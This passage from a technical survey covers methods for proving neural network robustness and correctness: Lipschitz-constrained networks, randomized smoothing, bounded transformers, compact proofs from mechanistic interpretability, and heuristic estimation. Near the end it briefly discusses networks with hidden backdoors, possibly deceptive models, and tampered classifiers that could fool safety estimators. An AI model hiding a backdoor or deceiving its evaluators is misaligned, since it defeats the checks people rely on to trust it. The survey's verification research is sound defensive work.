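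## Networks with a fixed limit on sensitivity

Murray's certifier computes a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and the LHCb trigger networks also rely on such a bound. If designers fix the bound before training, one ordinary run of the network on any input is enough to compute a robustness certificate for that input. This makes it practical to certify much larger networks than branch and bound can handle.

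### From a score to a radius

Take a classifier that answers "yes" when its score f(x) is positive and "no" when it is negative, and let K be a bound on the Lipschitz constant of f. An attacker who wants to change the answer has to bring the score to zero, but moving the input by a distance d changes the score by at most Kd. The answer therefore cannot change within a distance of

|f(x)| / K.

With a score of 1.2 and K = 2, this distance is 0.6.

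With several classes, the radius depends on the lead of the highest score over the second-highest. *Lipschitz Thinking* gives it as

lead / (√2 · K).

The √2 is there because a change can lower one score while raising another. The photograph in the previous section scored 3.0 for "cat" and 2.5 for "dog", so in a network with K = 1 its certified radius would be 0.5/√2, or about 0.35.

These radii are straight-line (ℓ2) distances, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 steps out of 255, or all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 photograph to change by about 0.09 of a step each. The certificates in the previous section limited the change to each value separately, so the two kinds of radius are not directly comparable. A limit of 2/255 per value allowed a CIFAR-10 image to change by a straight-line distance of up to 111/255.

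Lowering K by rescaling the scores does not increase the certified radius. Dividing every score by K gives any network a bound of 1, but it also divides the lead by K, so the radius stays the same. Training therefore has to produce large leads while the bound stays fixed, and the usual losses penalise any image whose correct class leads by less than √2 · K · ε. *Lipschitz Thinking* compares an ordinary network with a constrained one around the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's lead is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The constrained network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

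### Why the layers should preserve distances

If one layer can at most double the distance between two inputs and the next can at most triple it, together they can multiply it by at most six. Multiplying the layer bounds always gives a valid K, but often a very loose one. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, but the product of their bounds is 4. With ten such pairs, the product is more than a million, although the network still returns its input unchanged.

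Orthogonal matrices avoid this slack. They rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so each matrix, and any product of them, has a bound of 1 that is exact in every direction. The layer that replaces two inputs with their sum and difference is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by √2. Ten such layers multiply every distance by exactly 32, which equals the product of their bounds, whereas interval bounds gave 1,024.

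The functions between the linear layers also affect the bound. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, but it reduces the distance between any two negative numbers to zero. The two-ReLU network in the first section computes the absolute value, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product of its layer bounds is 2. A unit that computes the absolute value directly has the exact bound of 1.

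### LipNeXt

Most networks of this kind used to have no more than 32 million weights, because keeping the matrices orthogonal took so much computation. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built one with two billion weights.

An ordinary training step adds a small correction to a weight matrix, which generally stops it from being orthogonal. Earlier methods either pushed the matrix back with a penalty, which only gets it close, or recomputed an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights at every step. LipNeXt instead multiplies the matrix X by a small rotation:

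new X = X · exp(Δ).

Here Δ is a matrix in which each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal. The exponential of such a matrix is a rotation, so the weights stay in the set of orthogonal matrices (the orthogonal manifold). In two dimensions, Δ contains a single angle, and the step turns X by that angle.

Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but training steps are so small that I + Δ + Δ²/2 is usually close enough. For a rotation of 0.03 radians, this approximation stretches lengths by about one part in ten million. The program adds more terms for larger steps. After each pass through the data, it also replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one so the errors don't build up.

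Convolutions, the small filters that most image classifiers use to combine neighbouring pixels, are harder to make orthogonal. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter applied to a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, assuming that the image wraps around at its edges. Such a filter only shifts the image, possibly flipping its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses plain shifts. In each block, one-sixteenth of the channels move one pixel up, another sixteenth down, and so on for left and right, while the remaining three-quarters stay where they are. The whole block computes

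Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b),

where S is the shift, R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels, and p tells the network where each pixel is. The function σ takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels. Adding p and b moves all inputs equally, so it doesn't affect the distances between them. No step can increase a distance, so K = 1 for the whole network.

Although the shifts are simple, removing them reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent. Shifting every channel reduced it to 79.0 per cent, perhaps because the network then loses information about position.

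### What two billion weights achieve

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the largest LipNeXt reaches 57.0 per cent clean and 41.2 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A separate network trained for a radius of 1 reaches 41.0 and 22.4 per cent.

At the larger radius, this is a clear advance on the 14.2 per cent certified accuracy of an earlier network, LiResNet. The progress at 36/255 is less impressive. BRONet, which has only 86 million weights, had already certified 40.7 per cent after training on extra images from a generative model. LipNeXt used no such images, but with 23 times as many weights it improved on BRONet by only half a point in certified accuracy and 4.7 points in clean accuracy.

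Hu and colleagues studied scaling on 400 of ImageNet's classes at a radius of 1. Making the layers four times as wide, and so using about 16 times as many weights, raised clean accuracy from 40.5 to 51.7 per cent and certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. The gains from extra depth levelled off much sooner, and going from 32 layers to 128 added only 0.6 points of certified accuracy. On all 1,000 classes, doubling the network from one billion weights to two billion added 0.9 points at 36/255 and 1.3 points at a radius of 1. If every doubling kept adding 0.9 points, reaching 50 per cent certified accuracy on ImageNet at 36/255 would take roughly two trillion weights.

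More data may be an easier way to improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt with 512 million weights, trained with generated images, reached 92.7 per cent clean accuracy and 81.7 per cent certified accuracy at 36/255. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher than that of the ordinary seven-layer network in the previous section, which reached 91.27 per cent with about a thirtieth as many weights and no extra images.

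There is no such parity on ImageNet, where ordinary classifiers, some trained on much more data, have exceeded 85 per cent for years. The gap is therefore at least 28 points at the small radius and 44 at the large one.

The certificate also depends on computing K correctly. A popular method for finding a layer's largest stretch approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a K that is too small and a radius that is too large. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes how researchers exploited flaws in one published certifier. The certifier approved 98.42 per cent of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on most of them. LipNeXt doesn't estimate K this way, but it trains in low precision, so its guarantee holds only if rounding errors don't push the matrices away from orthogonality.

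### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing puts the limit on sensitivity around the network instead of inside it. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let σ now be the standard deviation of the noise, and p the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label. If p is above one half, the answer cannot change within a radius of

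σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

This is the same certificate as before. Noise smooths the classifier, so Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, however erratic the original classifier is. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by K = 1/σ gives the formula. Smoothing therefore works with any network, including networks that could not themselves be verified.

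The program can't compute p exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from the votes. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses 10,000 copies and accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of error per image. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, the lower limit on p is only 0.9993, which caps the radius at about 1.6 when σ = 0.5. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to recognise.

The ImageNet results are far better than LipNeXt's:

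| Method | Network runs per image | Clean accuracy | Certified at about 36/255 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt trained for 36/255 | 1 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |
| LipNeXt trained for 1 | 1 | 41.0% | – | – | 22.4% |
| Smoothed ResNet | 2,000 | – | 56.1% | – | – |
| Smoothed classifier with denoiser | 10,000 | 74.4% | – | 64.4% | 52.4% |

The ResNet result comes from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), and the last row is a baseline that Sun and colleagues report. In that baseline, a ready-made image generator with 552 million weights removes the noise from the image, and a ready-made classifier with 305 million weights then labels it. Much of smoothing's advantage comes from being able to use strong existing models like these. Hu and colleagues point out that smoothing takes so much computation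 that most evaluations have used 1,000 test images or fewer, but sampling error can't account for a gap of 30 points.

Sun and colleagues also choose the noise level separately for each image. At a radius of 2, plain smoothing with σ = 0.5 certifies no images, while σ = 1 certifies 24.0 per cent but lowers clean accuracy to 56.0 per cent. Their version certifies 17.0 per cent and keeps clean accuracy at 74.0 per cent. For the proof to hold, the method must also certify that nearby images would get the same noise level, which takes a second round of voting.

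The drawback of smoothing is the amount of computation it needs. Standard smoothing takes 14 seconds per small CIFAR-10 image on a consumer graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images with 100,000 noisy copies of each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 108 seconds per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports running nearly ten times faster by calculating the effect of the noise, so that it needs fewer samples.

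Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the certification step to a single run, plus 50 runs to choose the label, by weakening the guarantee. Their test, tuned on a sample of typical images, approves 56 per cent of ImageNet images, compared with 70 per cent for full smoothing. The weaker guarantee allows up to 5 per cent of future images, on average, to be approved even though an attack has changed their label. That average is over typical images, so it gives little assurance if an attacker can choose which image to alter.

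Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1 per cent error rate rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, and that reducing it would take many more copies. This seems overstated, because the chance of error comes from the program's own random noise, not the choice of image, and cutting it from one in a thousand to one in a million only roughly doubles the number of copies. Running a network thousands of times for every answer is the more serious obstacle, especially for large language models.

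### Transformers with a bound

A Lipschitz certificate would avoid that drawback, but transformers are hard to bound. Their attention layers replace the vector for each word with a weighted average of the vectors for other words, and the weights depend on products of pairs of vectors. The slope of a product has no fixed limit, just as x² gets steeper as x grows. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes that a limit exists if the vectors have bounded length, but that it grows with the square root of the number of words. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) identifies the standard normalisation step as a second problem. This step divides a vector by the spread of its entries, so its sensitivity grows without limit as that spread approaches zero.

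Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed the normalisation, rescaled attention and, after each training step, capped how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. They also replaced the usual sum of each block's input and output with a weighted average, which keeps the overall bound at 1 if every block has a bound of 1. With the sum, a block with a bound of 1 can still double the distance between two inputs, so 24 blocks could multiply it by 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

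They tested this on a model with 145 million weights that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in internet text:

| Model | Cap on each matrix | Bound K | Token accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Tightly constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Loosely constrained | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Very loosely constrained | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

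The tightly constrained model is much worse than its accuracy suggests. Its average uncertainty is about that of a choice among 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the ordinary model. The last model matches the ordinary one but needed four times as much training text.

The network's bound, K, becomes very large because it is the product of the layer bounds. With a cap of 16, a block of two matrices can stretch distances by up to 16 × 16 / 1.13, or about 227 times. In a network with 24 blocks, averaging reduces this to about 10 per block, which would already give a K of about 10²⁴. Attention raises the bound far more, because its sensitivity grows with the size of its inputs, and the bound on that size also rises from layer to layer.

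A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify anything. Even if the top token led by 10 points, the certified radius would be less than 10⁻²⁶³. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so no two different inputs are within that radius of each other.

The small activations suggest that the model operates far from this worst case, but the researchers measured them on a single batch of 393,000 tokens, which doesn't prove that they stay small on other inputs. Small activations also don't imply low sensitivity, since a function can stay between −1 and 1 and still be arbitrarily steep. The model's true Lipschitz constant may well be far below 10²⁶⁴, but a smaller bound would need its own proof.

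Even a bound of K = 10 allows the score of a single token to change by much more than ten, because it limits only the root-mean-square change over the scores of all possible next tokens. Newhouse and colleagues tested resistance to attack only on small image classifiers, where a network with a bound of 15 withstood larger changes to its input than an equally accurate one with a bound of about 7,600.

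According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026), no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and Lipschitz limits are more useful for keeping transformer training stable than for certification. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) studies which functions Lipschitz continuous transformers can represent and lists several attempts to certify vision transformers. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) uses a Lipschitz constraint to help language models learn "impossible" languages, which are artificial languages whose rules no human language follows.

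### When one word should change the answer

Suppose a classifier decides whether a report describes a bridge as safe. "The bridge is now safe" and "The bridge is not safe" differ by one letter, and the classifier should answer them differently. A certificate that no single-word change alters its correct answer to the first sentence would prove that it gets the second one wrong.

Some sensitivity limits can still be useful for text, because a certificate depends on how it measures distance. Language models turn words into vectors called embeddings, and the bounds of Newhouse and colleagues apply to distances between embeddings. A model with low K can still treat the two sentences differently if the embeddings of "now" and "not" are far enough apart. But then we can infer little from a radius about which sentences it covers. It might include no other real sentence, or it might include one with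 the opposite meaning.

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) argue against global Lipschitz bounds for language models, partly because of this mismatch. They add that the bounds compound over layers and blur attention, which sometimes has to pick out one word sharply. They conclude that the certificates are "too weak to justify the capability loss", and the results above support that conclusion for today's transformers. However, the bounds don't compound in every deep network, since LipNeXt, which doesn't use attention, keeps K at 1 through 32 layers. The claim about blurring is plausible, but the drop from 39 to 21 per cent doesn't show how much of the loss comes from attention and how much from the other constraints.

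One response is to measure distance on the text itself. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) derives Lipschitz bounds for text classifiers in terms of insertions, deletions and substitutions. One run of the network is then enough to certify that a given number of edits can't change the answer. This specification is clear and sensible for typing errors, but it treats changing "now" to "not" like any other edit, even though that change can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

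Smoothing has the same difficulty. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts it to language models by classifying many versions of a text, each based on a random selection of its words, and counting each result as a vote. If each version keeps 5 words out of 20, a given word is missing from 75 per cent of them. Replacing that word can therefore change at most a quarter of the votes, so no single replacement can overturn an answer with more than 75 per cent of the vote. But the same limit applies when the word is "not". If the versions without "not" produce enough "safe" votes to make up more than half of the total, the classifier must call the bridge safe whether or not the text includes the word.

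Another approach is to allow only changes that should preserve the meaning. *S-GBT* (2026) certifies text classifiers against replacing words with synonyms, which it defines as a word's nearest neighbours among the embeddings. The value of the proof therefore depends on whether those neighbours really are synonyms. Words with opposite meanings, such as "safe" and "unsafe", often appear in similar contexts, and embeddings can place them close together. If such a pair is treated as synonyms, the specification requires the classifier to give the same answer after the swap, even when the correct answer has changed.

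## Small transformers proved correct from their mechanism

A proof that a model's answer stays the same is of limited use when a single word can change the right answer. A proof that the answer is right would be more useful, and for some tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, the right answer has an exact definition. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task and proved lower bounds on their accuracy over all possible lists.

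Mechanistic interpretability means working out, from a network's weights, the steps by which it computes its answer. Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but this quickly takes too long as the number of inputs grows. A compact proof uses the network's mechanism to cover many inputs at once, so it needs less computation, but it usually proves a lower accuracy than the network actually has.

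### How the networks find the largest number

Each list has four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Each network has about 8,300 weights and a single attention head, the component that determines how much each number counts, but none of the ReLU layers found in ordinary transformers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starts, and on average they pick the largest number in 99.92 per cent of lists.

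All 151 transformers work in the same two steps. First, attention gives each number a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each unit increase in the number. Second, the network copies the numbers to the output in proportion to those weights, so the largest number gets the highest score. The order of the numbers and a direct connection that bypasses attention both have little effect.

When the list is 10, 12, 49, 50, average figures for the 151 networks put about 77 per cent of the attention on 50, 23 per cent on 49 and almost none on the other two numbers. Copying raises a number's score above the rest by about 22 points times its share of the attention, so 50 beats 49 by about (0.77 − 0.23) × 22 = 12 points. When the list is 49, 49, 49, 50, the three 49s together get 47 per cent of the attention, and 50 leads by only about 1.5 points. The direct connection typically adds or subtracts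 about 2.5 points, so it could reverse the answer here.

### From the mechanism to a proof

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million lists, which takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per network. A much shorter proof considers only lists with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number (where the network reads off its answer) and one other. Attention produces a weighted average, so if a mixture of smaller numbers makes the network answer wrongly, repeating only the most misleading of them does too. Gross and colleagues prove that a network is right on a list if it is right on all the three-value lists that keep the original list's largest and last numbers and use only values from that list. The program also computes the contribution of each pair of numbers once and reuses it. The shorter proof takes about 34 million operations, four million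 times fewer than brute force, and proves an accuracy of 95.31 per cent.

Gross and colleagues wrote 100 even shorter strategies, bringing the total to 102. These bound parts of the network separately, so they lose information as interval bounds do. Suppose one part of a score is y and another is −y, where y runs from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives −10. If the mechanism shows that the second part depends almost entirely on y, the proof can move the second part's average for each y into the first part before taking the minimum, which recovers the true value of 0. This raised the accuracy that one strategy could prove from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

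| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Three-value lists only | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Parts bounded separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Attention also reduced to its main pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Cheaper bound on what that reduction leaves out | 2 million | 31.6% |
| Cheaper bound on the direct connection as well | 2 million | 28.3% |

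Shorter proofs generally give weaker bounds. The last four strategies take similar amounts of computation, partly because Gross and colleagues found no short way to check the copying step, so every strategy multiplies out that step's matrices in full. Proofs of the same length tended to give higher bounds when the explanation was more accurate, meaning that the network's attention was closer to the simplified pattern.

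The 95.31 per cent bound leaves about 790,000 lists unproved, although the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. Brute force is feasible for lists this short and gives the exact accuracy, so saving computation matters more for longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the three-value method proved an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes.

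### Errors without structure

Gross and colleagues met the main obstacle when they tried to shorten the part of the proof about attention. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. The product is almost entirely one pattern, in which attention grows with the size of the number. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. A shorter proof would reduce each matrix to its main pattern before multiplying.

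Each reduction leaves a small remainder, and the proof must assume that the remainders combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy it could prove was trivial. For example, a thousand remainders of 0.01 add up to 10 if they all have the same sign, but to only about 0.3 if their signs are random. A proof can't use the smaller figure without showing that the remainders largely cancel, and checking that may take as much work as the multiplication the reductions were meant to avoid.

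Gross and colleagues call these errors structureless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, compact proofs will stay limited even if interpretability improves, because even a perfect account of the mechanism would leave the noise around it unexplained.

### Other tasks, and a route to automation

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The networks' main task was to combine two shuffles of five objects into one. There are 120 shuffles and therefore 14,400 pairs. Two earlier accounts of how such networks work disagreed, and Wu and colleagues found a symmetry missing from both. For shuffles x and y, the score of a candidate answer z depends almost entirely on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is what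 remains of z after undoing x and y. For the right answer, this is always the shuffle that moves nothing, so in a perfectly symmetrical network, checking one pair would be enough for all 14,400.

The proof constructs an idealised network with exact symmetry, computes the margin by which the right answer wins in it, and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. It ran three times faster than brute force and proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the trained networks. The saving is modest, but the older explanations alone gave no useful bound, so attempting a proof exposed gaps in them. For similar reasons, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to judge explanations, although Jaburi also worked on the group-operation proofs.

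Writing a new proof by hand for every network would not scale. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate one from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's activations at many layers as combinations of a few features. The proof follows the features through the model and keeps a running bound on the error:

error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error,

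where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. With K = 2 and a new error of 0.1 at each layer, the bound reaches about 102 after ten layers. The experiments used a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories. The bounds proved nothing about the whole model, although within a single ReLU layer they were still informative.

### Circuits certified around one input

Interpretability researchers usually identify a circuit, the set of components responsible for a behaviour, by studying particular inputs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask whether such a finding still holds when the input changes slightly. They let every number in the words' embeddings change by up to ε and try to prove that an attention head still gives the most weight to the same word.

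Their method is more precise because it uses the fact that attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose three words have weights in the ranges [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two words to tie at 0.5. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first word has the largest weight.

Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, that attend to repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences. At ε = 0.0005, they certified one head on every sentence and the other on only 1.7 per cent of them, a difference that ordinary inspection would miss. At ε = 0.002, they could not certify either head on any sentence.

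The largest model they tested is GPT-2 medium, with 355 million weights. The table compares their certified rates with the share of cases in which an attack found no change:

| Network and property | ε | Certified | No change found | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124 million weights), first-layer attention | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 s |
| GPT-2 small, second-layer attention | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 s |
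| GPT-2 medium, second-layer attention | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 45 min |
| GPT-2 small, next token among 20 candidates | 0.002 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 18 s |

The certified share in the last row drops to 40 per cent (20 of the 50 inputs) against GPT-2's full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

Only the result in the first row is strictly proved. Beyond the first layer, the method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation and estimates its error from samples, multiplied by a safety factor. Zhang and colleagues describe all their certificates as sound and report that attacks found no false ones in 450 trials, but that is evidence from testing. They also give an analytical bound that avoids sampling, but it is much looser.

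The neighbourhoods are also too small to contain any other text, because their radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different token. For a much smaller model, BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues tried a region that contains five paraphrases of a sentence. In the first layer, they could certify one head's main target in 43 to 57 per cent of cases, and the other's in 0 to 57 per cent. These certificates cover only where a head attends, and a model can give the wrong answer even when the head attends to the right word.

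### Designing the mechanism

All these proofs start with networks produced by ordinary training. A network built to have an exact mechanism can be far easier to prove correct. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center, includes one with ten weights. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and should give the position of the smaller one. The trained version is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

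ARC also built a version by hand. It first stores ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), whose difference is x₀. It then computes ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁) and subtracts one from the other, so that the first position scores x₁ − x₀ and the second scores x₀ − x₁. The first score is higher exactly when x₀ is the smaller number. This proves the network correct for every pair of different numbers, without checking any cases. The trained network does nearly the same computation, but two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000.

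ARC's trained network for lists of ten numbers has 16 neurons, 432 weights and an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. ARC could explain five of the neurons, which have few strong connections. One of them tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. ARC has not managed to explain the other 11, most of which are densely connected. A hand-built network with 22 neurons reaches 99 per cent accuracy.

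This suggests training networks to have few connections, because a thousand tiny weights can add a lot to a worst-case error, while weights of exactly zero add nothing. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, published in November 2025, have few connections, although they were designed for interpretability rather than proof. Training holds most of the weights at zero, and pruning then isolates the few connections that perform a task, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code. The circuits were about a sixteenth of the size of those in ordinary models with similar losses, but the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability. The evidence for the circuits comes from switching off the rest of the network and measuring performance on examples, so it isn't a proof. Sparsity should shorten proofs, but it isn't known by how much, since the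 remaining errors can still grow from layer to layer.

Bilinear layers replace the ReLU with a product of two linear functions of the input, so every output is a quadratic function. This needn't reduce performance, since a bilinear layer predicted text slightly better than a ReLU layer in Noam Shazeer's 2020 comparison of transformer layers. Standard linear algebra quickly finds the exact maximum of a sum of such products over all inputs within a given straight-line distance of zero, whereas finding the exact maximum is generally infeasible with ReLUs.

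However, bilinear layers make exact proofs easy only for a shallow network and a convenient set of inputs. If each input can instead vary separately between 0 and 1, a bilinear layer can compute the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over the edges of a graph. The largest possible sum is again the answer to Max-Cut, so finding it is as hard as it was for ReLUs. Stacking two layers gives polynomials of degree four, which are hard to maximise even within a fixed distance of zero.

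Another option would be to penalise complicated mechanisms during training. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tests a penalty that concentrates the input to each neuron on a single feature. The strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30 to 60 per cent, and the crosscoder reconstructed the activations almost as well as before. But the training changed only the crosscoder, not the language model's weights. A similar penalty on the model itself might make proofs easier, but it could also make the model less capable.

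### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC drew a different lesson from compact proofs. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that provable guarantees won't work for large networks, because a proof must rule out every harmful coincidence among millions of interactions. Mathematicians can't even prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has found a reason to expect otherwise. ARC therefore wants to estimate a network's behaviour by assuming that its parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and to revise the estimate when someone does. It calls the result a heuristic explanation. For the same networks that find the largest number, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

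The absolute-value network from the first section shows how this works. Let x follow a standard normal distribution. Each ReLU then has an average output of 0.399, and adding the two gives the network's correct average, 0.798. Unlike interval limits, averages add up correctly whether or not the parts depend on each other. Treating the ReLUs as independent gives a variance of 0.68, but the true variance is 0.36, because when one ReLU is positive the other is zero. The method gets the variance right once it also tracks their covariance, which is −0.159.

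*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this to larger networks. Its methods pass averages, covariances and higher-order statistics of the same kind, called cumulants, from layer to layer without running the network on any inputs. In ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best methods sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The paper also proves that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomials in place of ReLUs, this advantage grows in proportion to the width when the required error is small enough. The methods often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised the code for the hardware.

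The greatest potential benefit is in estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so we would need about 10¹⁸ sampled runs to observe it once. ARC's *Competing with sampling* points out that someone who knows this structure can estimate the three failure probabilities separately with about three million samples and multiply the results. ARC hopes eventually to train models to reduce the estimated probability of catastrophe. This training could penalise a model that behaves well on every training example but would act dangerously in some rare situation.

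All of this depends on extending the methods to trained networks, but the 2026 result covers only networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order statistics important, which the method drops. By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training adjusts only the output weights. But the largest network in AlgZoo that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC says that matching sampling on the 432-weight network would be a major breakthrough. In his August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described this as surprisingly difficult for networks of that size.

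### The case against giving up proof

Unlike a heuristic estimate, a proved bound can't overstate how safe a network is, though it may be too low to be useful. If the three failures in the example share a hidden cause and always happen together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the heuristic estimate. An undetected link like this is most worrying in a model that might be deceptive.

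ARC also doesn't require the estimator to check the explanation it receives, which a second program would build by tracking the network's training. ARC argues that the estimator only needs to be accurate on average over training runs, and that some facts about a network can't be verified briefly, such as that its designer picked the unluckiest of many random candidates. This approach is reasonable for a developer who controls the whole process, but it offers little protection when the weights come from someone else. The tampered classifiers in Murray's experiments show that this is a practical risk.

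Cryptography sets a further limit. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, by a critic who spent about three months at ARC, notes that a network can have a surprising property for a reason that nobody can find without a secret key. The critic now accepts that ARC has identified a real class of questions combining logic and statistics, but still expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the programme to fail on cases like this. Proofs face the same obstacle, but a sound verifier returns "unknown" when a network has a hidden backdoor, whereas an estimator that assumes no hidden structure may report that the network is safe.

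## Language models with a bounded chance of leaving their domain

A company that offers a chatbot for health questions may be satisfied with a proof that users can almost never get it to write about something else, whatever they type. Researchers have proved limits of this kind for a model with eight billion weights. This was possible because the proof treats the model as a black box, so it doesn't depend on how the model works inside. Proofs that follow the computation through the layers still cover only much smaller models.

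### How far direct verification reaches

The main obstacle is again the products in attention. Methods that use linear bounds, such as CROWN, have to enclose each product between two planes. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then xy is at most x and at most y. The smaller of x and y is a tighter upper bound than either alone, but it has a crease where x = y, and a verifier that kept every crease would soon have too many cases to handle.

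Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write the creased limit with a ReLU:

min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y).

A ReLU is never below a line through zero with a slope α between 0 and 1. Putting that line in place of the ReLU gives

xy ≤ (1 − α)x + αy,

which is flat again for any fixed α. The earlier method always used α = 0. The new one adjusts α separately for every product, in the same way that α,β-CROWN adjusts its lines for ordinary ReLUs, until it has proved the answer or run out of steps. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose two other families of adjustable bounds for the same products.

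Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested ten classifiers that decide whether a review is positive. The deepest had six layers, each 512 numbers wide, and one was TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. In each of the 1,400 tasks, the embedding of a single word could move a short distance. On the six-layer models, the new method certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as the old method did. On one of the two review collections, the new method took 16 minutes per task, while the old one took 11 seconds. They also removed the division by the spread from the normalisation step of their own transformers.

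These models only choose between two labels. Ladner and Althoff (2026) state in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to the full GPT-2 model, which generates text. They instead verify one layer at a time, using a replacement network for part of the model whose few active features people can label. Their proofs limit how far the replacement's output can be from the layer's own. Training one replacement to reduce the verifier's bound cut the proved error by about 90 per cent, so certified training helps here too. But each proof starts from a region around sampled activations, because the verifier can't track the original set of inputs all the way to the layer being checked. Zhang and colleagues' certificates for GPT-2 have a similar gap beyond the first layer.

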